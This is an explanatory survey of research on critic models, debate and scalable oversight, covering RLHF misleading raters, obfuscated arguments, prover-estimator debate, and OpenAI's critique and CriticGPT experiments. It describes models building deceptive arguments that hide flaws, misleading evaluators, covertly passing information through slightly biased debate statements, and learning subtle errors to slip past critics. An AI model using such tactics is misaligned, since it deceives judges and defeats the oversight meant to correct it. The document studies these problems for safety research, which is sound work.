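# Training language models to find flaws and deception in model-written arguments, and whether skill learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones

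## What a critic model does, and what "easy" and "hard" mean

A critic is a language model that assesses another model's output, such as a proof, summary, computer program or argument, and describes what is wrong with it. This written description is called a critique. It goes to a judge, the person or model that makes the final decision about the output. Any capable language model can act as a critic if asked. Researchers also make critics by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job. The prompted baseline is the score a model gets when it is asked to do the job without fine-tuning. To show that training worked, a trained critic has to score higher than this baseline.

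### The problem critics are meant to solve

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's opinions of their answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and further training adjusts the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. This method penalizes errors only when raters catch them. If raters miss an error and the faulty answer reads better than a correct one, training favors the faulty answer.

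Raters do miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) used critics to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators checked summaries that other people had deliberately written to contain important but subtle flaws. They spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when shown eight model-written critiques of each summary.

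It is harder to show that training on ratings teaches models to mislead the raters. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) that training made their models more convincing to evaluators but not more accurate. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reviewed the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). In one experiment, a model had to answer a question about a long story and argue for its answer. The setup cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. With full stories, a newer base model and a few other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original run. The reviewers repeated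 only one experiment and none of the work with human evaluators, and they still consider the incentive to mislead real. But these flaws make the original study weak evidence about how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a model whose work the judge cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) targets situations where models have knowledge or abilities that people lack, or where they are trying to mislead us. Typical examples of such work are proposed experiments and long research plans, and the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* uses both. A critic helps if it can point the judge to something specific that the judge is able to check. For this to work, the critic has to tell good work from bad better than the judge does, and the judge has to verify the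 critique rather than take it on trust. The same post recommends auditing both conditions before anyone relies on the method.

An early version of the research question appears in a May 2022 grant from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the FTX Foundation. It paid the University of Cambridge to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to find flaws in arguments written by other models, and to test whether this helped non-experts. This description comes from a secondary listing of the fund's awards. The fund's own June 2022 update (Future Fund, 2022) describes only selected grants, and this one is not among them. A fine-tuned critic might find real flaws without helping non-experts make better decisions, because they might not be able to follow its critiques or might also believe the mistaken ones.

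### Deciding that an argument is flawed, and saying where

Here is a short invented argument.

> 1. If the digits of a number add up to an even total, the number is not prime.
> 2. The digits of 1,001 add up to 2, which is even.
> 3. So 1,001 is not prime.

The conclusion is true, since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. But step 1 is false, because 11 is prime and its digits also add up to 2.

In the verdict task, a critic decides only whether the argument is sound or flawed. In the error-identification task, it must also say where the flaw is and what it consists of. In the example, a critic that works out the answer and compares conclusions will call the argument sound because the conclusions match. Another critic might answer "flawed, because 1,001 is prime", which earns full marks on the verdict task even though the reason is wrong. On a test set split evenly between sound and flawed arguments, random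 guessing earns about 50% on verdicts, but a critic is very unlikely to name step 1 and its counterexample by luck. A verdict score can therefore overstate how much a critic understands, and a verdict without an explanation gives the judge nothing to check.

OpenAI found that its models were better at predicting that one of their own answers was flawed than at writing a critique of it that people could understand, and this gap did not appear to shrink as models grew. OpenAI took this to mean that models know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate. The models may instead be picking up surface features that tend to go with bad answers, without identifying a specific flaw. Either way, training a model only to give verdicts may leave the judge without an explanation of the flaw, which is what helps most.

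Some researchers avoid needing a final verdict by evaluating an argument piece by piece. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. It could mark step 1 above as bad even though the conclusion is correct. The low score shows where the flaw is, but not what is wrong with the step.

### Errors, deceptive arguments and lies

Suppose a model wrote the argument about 1,001 because it garbled the rule for divisibility by 3, which does involve adding up digits. That would be a natural error, a mistake made while trying to answer correctly. If a researcher took a sound proof and swapped in the false rule on purpose, that would be an inserted error. Researchers already know where inserted errors are, so they don't have to pay an expert to find them. These errors may or may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

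A deceptive argument is written to make a reader accept a conclusion that its author has reason to think false, and it need not contain any false statement. For example, a model that has already factored 1,001 could write that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, that every prime above 5 passes the same three tests, and that 1,001 therefore looks like a prime. The first two claims are true, but the argument omits the fact that 7 divides 1,001. A critic that checks claims one at a time will find no flaw until it reaches the final inference. Unlike someone making an honest mistake, the author of a deceptive argument may have chosen to put the flaw where a reader is least likely to look, so a critic's record on honest mistakes is not enough to tell how well it would detect deception.

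Experimenters call a model's statement a lie if it contradicts what the model is shown to believe when asked neutrally. Suppose a model answers "no, it is 7 × 143" whenever someone simply asks whether 1,001 is prime, but then tells a customer that 1,001 is prime. The statement to the customer is a lie. Someone who sees only that statement can work out that it is false, but not that it is a lie, because a model that couldn't factor 1,001 could say the same thing by mistake. Detecting lies therefore requires evidence about the model as well as the text, whereas a critic can often judge an argument from the text alone.

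### How researchers score a critic

Suppose a critic gives verdicts on 100 arguments, 40 flawed and 60 sound. The counts are invented.

| | Critic answers "flawed" | Critic answers "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound arguments | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Precision is the share of the critic's accusations that are right, here 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the flawed arguments that it catches, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. It falls toward zero if either precision or recall does. The 20 sound arguments the critic accused are false alarms. On the error-identification task, a false alarm is any reported flaw that is not there or is too trivial to matter, so the count depends partly on how strict the grader is about triviality.

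These figures treat "flawed" as the positive class. With "sound" as the positive class, the same table gives an F1 of 0.73. A reader comparing two F1 scores needs to know which class each one treats as positive. For example, a useless critic that calls all 100 arguments sound gets an F1 of 0.75 on the sound class, slightly more than the working critic in the table, but zero on the flawed class. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes, makes the difference between the critics clear, at 0.70 for the working critic and 0.375 for the useless one.

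Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If the same critic reviews 1,000 arguments of which only 40 are flawed, it still catches 30 of them and still flags a third of the sound ones, which now means 320 false alarms. Precision drops from 0.60 to about 0.09. Errors are usually far more common in test sets than in competent work, so a critic that looks useful on a test set can produce mostly false alarms on competent work.

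Many detectors give a suspicion score rather than a yes or no. For these, researchers use AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen flawed (or lying) item above a randomly chosen sound one. For example, 40 flawed and 60 sound arguments make 2,400 such pairs, and if the flawed argument scores higher in 1,920 of them, AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not change with the proportion of flawed items, so it is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will have to read.

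### Four things "hard" can mean

Researchers train critics in the hope that skill learned on easy problems will carry over to hard ones. "Hard" has at least four meanings in this literature, and people switch between them.

A problem can be hard because it has more steps. Each line of a 200-line proof may be as easy to check as the lines of a three-line proof, but a critic has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a critic wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently each time. It will accept a sound three-step argument 97% of the time, but a sound 200-step argument only about 13% of the time. Easy-to-hard transfer is improvement on hard problems that comes from training on easier problems of the same kind. It is easiest to study when difficulty comes from length, because researchers can sort problems by length and keep the subject the same.

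A problem can also be hard because it requires specialist knowledge. For example, a two-line argument for a medical treatment might depend on whether two drugs are safe to take together. A critic that does not know this cannot work it out by reasoning more carefully, and will not learn it from practice on long algebra problems. A habit might carry over from that practice, such as checking whether each step follows from the last. Improvement on one subject or type of error that comes from training on another is called cross-domain transfer. There is no general reason to expect as much of this transfer as of transfer from short algebra problems to long ones.

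Hardness can also be relative to the judge. The drug argument is too hard for most laypeople to assess but routine for a pharmacist. Researchers test oversight by less knowledgeable judges with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* turned into an experimental method for present-day models. The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows less than experts but more than some other group of people. That other group tries to reach correct decisions using the model and the oversight method being tested, without consulting the experts. The experts then score the result. A critic that performs well on its own can still fail in such an experiment if the judges cannot tell its good objections from its bad ones.

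The summary experiment described earlier was easy by this standard. OpenAI noted that people understand summarization well, that they can evaluate a summary in only about ten minutes, and that its models were no better at the task than people were. The rise from 27% to 45% suggests that critiques help people notice flaws they could have found themselves with more time or attention. The experiment did not measure how well people judge work beyond their understanding.

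In the last sense, a problem is hard because nobody can check the answer. There may be no agreed way to establish whether a ten-year research plan is good, or whether an argument in ethics succeeds. This differs from a problem that is beyond the judge, because no expert knows the answer either. It also removes the usual source of training data, since there are no labels for rewarding correct verdicts. The two tasks again differ in what can be checked. A critic may still be able to show that a research plan contains an arithmetic error or relies on a misquoted result, and a judge can confirm this, but nobody can confirm that a plan with no reported flaws is sound.

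A critic can get better at problems that are hard in one of these senses without getting better at the others. For example, training may help a critic go from three-step to thirty-step algebra, but that test keeps the same subject, has an answer key and involves no human judge to persuade. To study uncheckable problems, researchers have to simulate them by taking questions with known answers, withholding the answers during training, and then using them to score the results. These experiments therefore cover only questions that someone has already been able to answer.

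## Theory: why finding a flaw might be easier than judging a whole argument, and where that reasoning fails

For questions that nobody can answer yet, the case for critics has to rest on reasoning about why they should help. That reasoning starts from the idea that showing a bad argument is bad may take much less work than judging the whole argument.

The argument about 1,001 relied on a false rule, that a number is not prime if its digits add up to an even total. The rule has to hold for every number, so a critic can refute it with one exception, such as 11. Many arguments are similarly easy to refute because the conclusion follows only if every step holds. The first premise, then, is that one flaw is enough to defeat an argument. The second is that the critic can find the flaw, and the third is that the judge can check the objection without solving the original problem, as anyone can with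 11. If all three premises are true, a judge who can only check small things can still reject large bad arguments. And when a capable critic has looked hard for a flaw and found none, the judge has some reason to believe the conclusion.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step and cites a software library's documentation. The second replies that the production system runs a different version of that library. A person can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

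In their slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras motivate the work with the principle that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. This supports the premise about the judge, who only has to verify. It offers less support for relying on the critic, who has to find the flaw, and that search may be long.

### What each round of argument adds

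Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned the idea into a game for training models. Two models take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting, but they also offer a mathematical analogy for how much an opponent's objections could add.

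In the analogy, an algorithm H stands in for the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists commonly use this as the standard for feasible computation. The players can compute anything. The table shows which questions H can settle as the number of statements grows.

| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Questions H can settle |
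|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts the question directly | P: questions H can solve alone |
| 1 | Some statement x makes H accept | NP: questions with a solution H can check |
| 2 | Some x makes H accept, whatever objection y follows | Σ₂P |
| n (fixed) | Some x makes H accept after every possible objection, given the best reply to it, and so on for n statements | ΣₙP |
| Growing polynomially with the question's length | As above, with no fixed limit | PSPACE: questions solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |

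Researchers believe that these classes keep getting larger down the table, though nobody has proved it.

An answer followed by a single critique makes two statements. Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on vacation and can compare any two places. Alice suggests Alaska. If a better place exists, Bob names it and wins, so Alice can win only by starting with the best one. But objections can also be flawed. Bob suggests Bali, Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's last reply might have chosen wrongly.

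With more rounds, a judge can settle questions about very large computations. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Asked to split her total, she says 95 are below 500 and 75 are above. These add up to 170, but the true total is 168, so at least one figure must be wrong, and Bob challenges the second. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do simple arithmetic and check whether that one number is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 halvings.

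Bob can only tell which half contains the false count by counting the primes himself, though. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, but Irving and colleagues do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Their one experiment also gave the players a lot of help. The judge was a classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two players chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The players picked each pixel by simulating thousands of games with the actual judge, and neither could misreport a pixel. A critic writing for a person cannot test its arguments on that person beforehand, and its opponent can make false claims.

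### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, the debater defending the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps is wrong. The honest critic can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

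A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge sees a complicated argument that one side defends and the other insists must be wrong somewhere. Checking a few steps does not help much, because nearly all the steps are fine whether or not the argument is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is not prime, without revealing any factor. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has no prime factors. At least one of those claims is false, but a critic who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano admit that this trick might not fool a judge. The honest side could argue that an error in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find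 than a factor, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They could not find a comparable way for a judge to spot the trick in the arguments about physics.

The method for building these arguments doesn't require knowing where the error is:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
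3. Argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer.
4. Do the same for the subclaim, and keep going.

After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible false assumptions that make a false conclusion easy to defend.

Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano laid out two that had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written down. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single small claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

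If the debaters can only do feasible computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check in full, with some help from random sampling. But then the debaters could simply write out their proofs and have a model check every step. A critic that reads a complete argument is still useful in that situation, but Barnes and Christiano gave up the hope that a critic could vouch for an argument far too long for anyone to read. They thought an argument could be trusted only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

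### Letting the critic give odds

Later protocols are meant to recover some of what was lost. In the one proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side with the correct answer can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for an AI to judge may be infeasibly long when written out for a human to judge.

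Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate changes the critic's job instead. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true and does not have to say where the flaw is. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a human can judge. Alice earns points according to how large Bob's errors are, but only if she gets their direction right.

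Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, his estimate is off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from making the flaw so hard to find that even she can't locate it.

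The guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. For a proof that needs all q of its steps, ρ is q, because an error in any step breaks it. For an argument d levels deep, the protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal, compared with q^d if Bob challenges subclaims at random. It can therefore need far fewer debates than random challenges for the drug question, but it needs about as many for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

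The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average across questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. A correct argument with no stable breakdown loses. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), about a billion for ten subclaims. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 revision fixes this by using each subclaim's probability on its own.

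Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with simpler rules. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support are miscounted, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If she instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single miscounted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him win by showing that one error would overturn her claim.

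Under these rules, debaters do better by being honest on each individual question, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average. But Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning a source of answers with no structure to exploit. So changing the rules of debate alone is not enough to handle long arguments in which every step matters.

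These results are about idealized players and don't show that a language model would learn the right strategy. But they suggest a problem with rewarding a critic only for naming a broken step, because the critic gets no credit for correctly doubting an obfuscated argument.

### When the judge cannot check, or the critic cannot explain

Even when the critic finds a flaw, the judge may not recognize it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The debaters can narrow the dispute to one inference, and the judge may be able to check its logical form without understanding the terms. It is not yet known whether people can do that reliably. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe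 its conclusion, so they may reject a sound objection to a popular mistake.

Finding one flaw is also rarely enough to refute an argument that adds up many pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if its author has overstated it. That helps with individual points, but the flaw may lie in how they fit together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results, even if a critic finds no error in any of them.

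Accurate statements can also serve purposes the judge has not considered. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a debater that slightly biases its reports to convey information about an unrelated question. Small enough biases do not change who wins, but the information can build up over many rounds. A critic that looks for false steps would have no reason to object.

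A critic can be right without being able to give an argument. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. An expert's concepts may come from long experience with cases, and a model may likewise have learned something from data that it cannot derive from simpler principles. If asked to show its reasoning, such a critic may give a different argument from the one that led it to the answer. The judge can ignore the unexplained doubt and lose real information, or accept it and go back to taking the critic on trust. Which is better depends on how often the critic has been right before, which is unknown for questions whose answers can't be checked.

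### Would skill on easy problems carry over?

Even a sound case for using critics leaves open whether training on easy problems can produce good ones. Two hypotheses give different answers.

The hopeful possibility is that the model already has the skill. A language model's initial training data includes corrected proofs, peer reviews, bug reports and many arguments between people. The model may have learned to recognize flaws from this text but still imitate the bland praise that is also common in it when someone asks for an opinion. Easy examples would then only have to teach the model to report the flaws it can already recognize. That habit could plausibly carry over to hard problems, because the harder skill of recognizing flaws didn't come from the new training. OpenAI's finding that its models could predict flaws better than they could describe them is consistent with this explanation.

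If this is right, a small amount of training data should be enough, and a well-written prompt should produce much of the same gain. The gain should also be limited to flaws the base model can already recognize. If it cannot recognize the flaw in a graduate-level proof, training it to report flaws in school algebra will not help.

The other hypothesis is that training teaches surface signs of the easy errors. Suppose researchers train a critic on inserted errors, and the altered steps tend to be slightly longer than the others. The critic could learn to flag long steps, and on a test set built the same way it would score as well as a critic that understood the mathematics. A natural error in a hard problem would not have that sign.

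A critic could learn a real skill that does not help on harder problems. Errors in algebra are usually steps that do not follow, but in a flawed research plan every step might make sense while the experiment measures the wrong thing.

A higher score on easy problems is consistent with both hypotheses. Researchers can learn more by changing how they insert the errors while keeping the difficulty fixed, asking the critic to locate the error, or raising the difficulty and comparing the result with the prompted baseline.

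A critic's measured accuracy can also become outdated if the model writing the arguments learns from the critic. Suppose the writer makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and the critic catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. It catches 82 of the 100, and half of the 18 it misses are subtle. Now suppose training against the critic cuts the obvious errors to 9 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged. The writer makes fewer errors, but the same critic now catches only about 48% of them, so its old score of 82% is too high. The writer could also learn to make subtle errors more often if they make its work look better.

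Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of selection in AI-written research, because training on human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice. They also expect errors unlike human ones. In their example, an AI doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A critic trained on human mistakes might not check the file name.

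### Training on one task and trusting another

Bowkis and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that plans to have AI agents do much of the research on making future AI systems safe could go wrong even if the agents don't try to sabotage the work. This is because the research includes what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, since the criteria are hard to write down, but people are good at it. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new system is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. In most fields, later work would eventually expose mistakes, but here developers might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

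One response is to train the agent on a related task that is easier to train for. The paper calls this related task the training proxy and the intended task the true task. In its example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. For a critic, the true task might be to find flaws in arguments about open research questions, and the proxy might be to find flaws in mathematics problems.

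For the proxy to be enough, the paper says, three things have to be true:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. That relationship still holds when the model moves from training to actual use.
3. The model's performance also survives the move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change from training to use, partly because developers can keep training a model on data from its use. The first condition, that the proxy tracks the true task, is harder to establish. Researchers would have to score the true task to check it, and they use a proxy because they can't do that. In the honesty example, a model that predicts existing tests perfectly has learned only what those tests measure.

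The paper describes two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, such as scalable oversight. The second solution is partly circular for critics, because critics are themselves a tool for scalable oversight. It can still work if critiques break a judgment into parts that people assess more reliably than the whole. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods do this well enough, because some parts will still require difficult judgments and the methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

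Bowkis and colleagues also describe the opposing view, citing a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. On this view, reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will lead to good performance on other tasks, including ones that are hard to supervise. Models already write well, for example, though good writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise even without an answer key, because people can tell good writing from bad. Developers can train on those judgments directly, so success at writing does not show that skill has spread from checkable tasks to tasks that people judge badly.

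That reply weakens the example but doesn't show that the prediction is false. The paper is an argument and reports no transfer experiment. It proposes testing the question on stand-ins whose answers are known, such as tasks that only experts can judge, or research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. A critic trained on easier problems could review such a project's early plans and drafts, and researchers could compare its objections with what later went wrong.

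## Critics trained on human-written critiques and inserted errors

In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI ran two experiments that trained critics on work people could still check, and later research builds on both. In the 2022 experiment, a model learned to imitate critiques written by people. In the 2024 experiment, people inserted bugs into code, and a model was trained with reinforcement learning to find them. Both experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so their scores matter less now than their methods.

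### Learning to critique by imitation

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment on misleading summaries described earlier. The main task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing what a text says about one topic, such as a story's setting. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 such questions, with answers, about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. A single model then learned several related tasks together.

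| Task | The model receives the text and | The model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | a question | a summary |
| Critiqueability | a question and an answer | yes or no: does the answer have a flaw? |
| Critique | a question and an answer | a description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | a question, an answer and a critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Refinement | a question and an answer, with or without a critique | a better answer |

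In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The model's summary put the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game, and the refined summary did.

In the critiqueability task, the model judges whether an answer contains a mistake, and in the critique task it identifies the mistake. One model learned both tasks, so if it could recognize a mistake when judging an answer, it should also have been able to recognize it when writing a critique.

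OpenAI collected the data in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote questions and answers, which OpenAI used to train a model. In the second, that model answered questions, and contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques of its flaws. Any answer rated below 7 needed at least one critique, and each critique had to make one specific point. In the third, a newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and contractors marked the helpful ones. The summarization training set contained 15,277 critiques, 31,279 critiqueability labels and 41,724 helpfulness labels.

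An answer counted as sound if the contractor found nothing wrong with it, so some of the "sound" labels were probably wrong. The critic also learned only to imitate the contractors' critiques, and Saunders and colleagues note that it was unlikely to write one that no contractor would have written.

To get more reliable labels, the researchers added four tasks that a program could check: adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words, answering multiple-choice reading questions and solving 3-SAT logic puzzles. A 3-SAT solver must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds, and a critique of a 3-SAT answer names one clause that fails. Programs labeled 100,000 of the model's answers as right or wrong and wrote critiques of the 50,000 wrong ones. The critic therefore trained on natural errors without anyone paying people to find them, but this works only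 where a program can recognize a mistake.

### What people found with the critic's help

In the main experiment, contractors listed flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques to choose from. They could accept a critique with one click, and they edited only 15% of those they accepted. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them. In model-written summaries, contractors found at least one flaw 54% of the time when working alone and 78% of the time with the critiques.

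Finding the extra flaws took little extra time. In an earlier version of the experiment, contractors found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes per summary in all three conditions.

A contractor who sees eight objections might accept bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the objections to them. The writers considered 71% of the objections valid when contractors had help and 73% when they did not. With help, the average number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Most of the increase was real, but much of it was minor complaints, often about something the summary had left out. The critic had also learned from the same group of contractors, so it may have shared their views about what counts as a flaw.

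Listing more flaws does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The researchers had first asked contractors to choose the better of two answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and could have been noise.

As a baseline, the study also used a general assistant that OpenAI had trained from the same starting model and prompted for critiques without training it on the task. Contractors found the fine-tuned critic's critiques helpful more often than the assistant's, but less often than those written by humans. Saunders and colleagues called the assistant's critiques surprisingly helpful, which fits the idea that the starting model already had some of the skill.

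### Knowing that an answer is bad and saying why

In the same paper, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much of what a model can detect reaches the people reading its critiques. They compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and critiquing them. To put all three on one scale, they used each ability to choose an answer and then measured how good the chosen answers were.

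1. The model answers the same question twice.
2. For the generator score, the researchers take one of its answers at random.
3. For the discriminator score, they take the answer that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
4. For the critique score, the model writes one critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers take the answer with the less damaging critique.
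5. People evaluate the chosen answers.

Because the two answers respond to the same question, the model cannot do well just by recognizing which questions are difficult. One measure compares the chosen answer with one picked at random from the same two. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because half the time the random pick is the chosen answer, which counts as a tie worth half a point, and otherwise the chosen answer wins.

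The differences between the three scores are the gaps.

| Gap | Calculation | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–discriminator | discriminator score minus generator score | The model can tell which of its own answers is worse |
| Generator–critique | critique score minus generator score | A person can choose better answers by checking the model's critiques |
| Critique–discriminator | discriminator score minus critique score | The model's verdicts are more useful than its critiques |

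The first two gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. In summarization, they may have grown slightly as models got larger. The positive critique–discriminator gap in summarization, described earlier, did not shrink as models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their verdicts improved about as much.

On the tasks with programmed checkers, the critique–discriminator gap was positive for 3-SAT but negative for addition and reading questions. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of these tasks, though it grew on reading questions.

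A negative gap means that critiques revealed more than the model's own verdicts. This can happen because a checker rejects wrong critiques, while the verdicts get no such correction. For example, a model can guess that the sixth digit of a sum should be 4, and the checker will throw the guess out if it is wrong.

A positive gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may be relying on surface features of bad answers. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes the writing style of a contractor whose answers tended to have flaws. Such a model would give useful verdicts even if it had not identified any specific flaw that its critiques left out.

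If the gap does reflect flaws that models recognize but don't explain, it would limit how much critics can help with training, because raters would still give high marks to some of the answers with those flaws. A critic with no gap would explain to people what is wrong with every answer it recognizes as bad.

A model trained only to give verdicts learns from human labels, and on hard tasks those labels may be wrong. A critic can, in principle, go beyond the labels that people could have provided without it. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common type of security hole that no human knows about. People would label code containing it as safe, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. But if a critic pointed out the hole, people might be able to confirm that it was real.

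In their own test on deception, however, verdicts worked better than critiques. The model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, either with its critiqueability score or by writing several critiques and using the helpfulness score of the best one. Writing more critiques improved the results of the critique method, but they seemed to level off below those of the critiqueability score. The researchers suspected that helpfulness scores were higher for nitpicks than for serious flaws.

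### Paying people to hide bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family of models and reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. Training it took six steps:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
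3. The contractor runs an existing critic three times on the altered code. If it finds the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to make the bug harder to find.
4. The contractor ranks four critiques of the code: three written by models and the contractor's own description of the bug.
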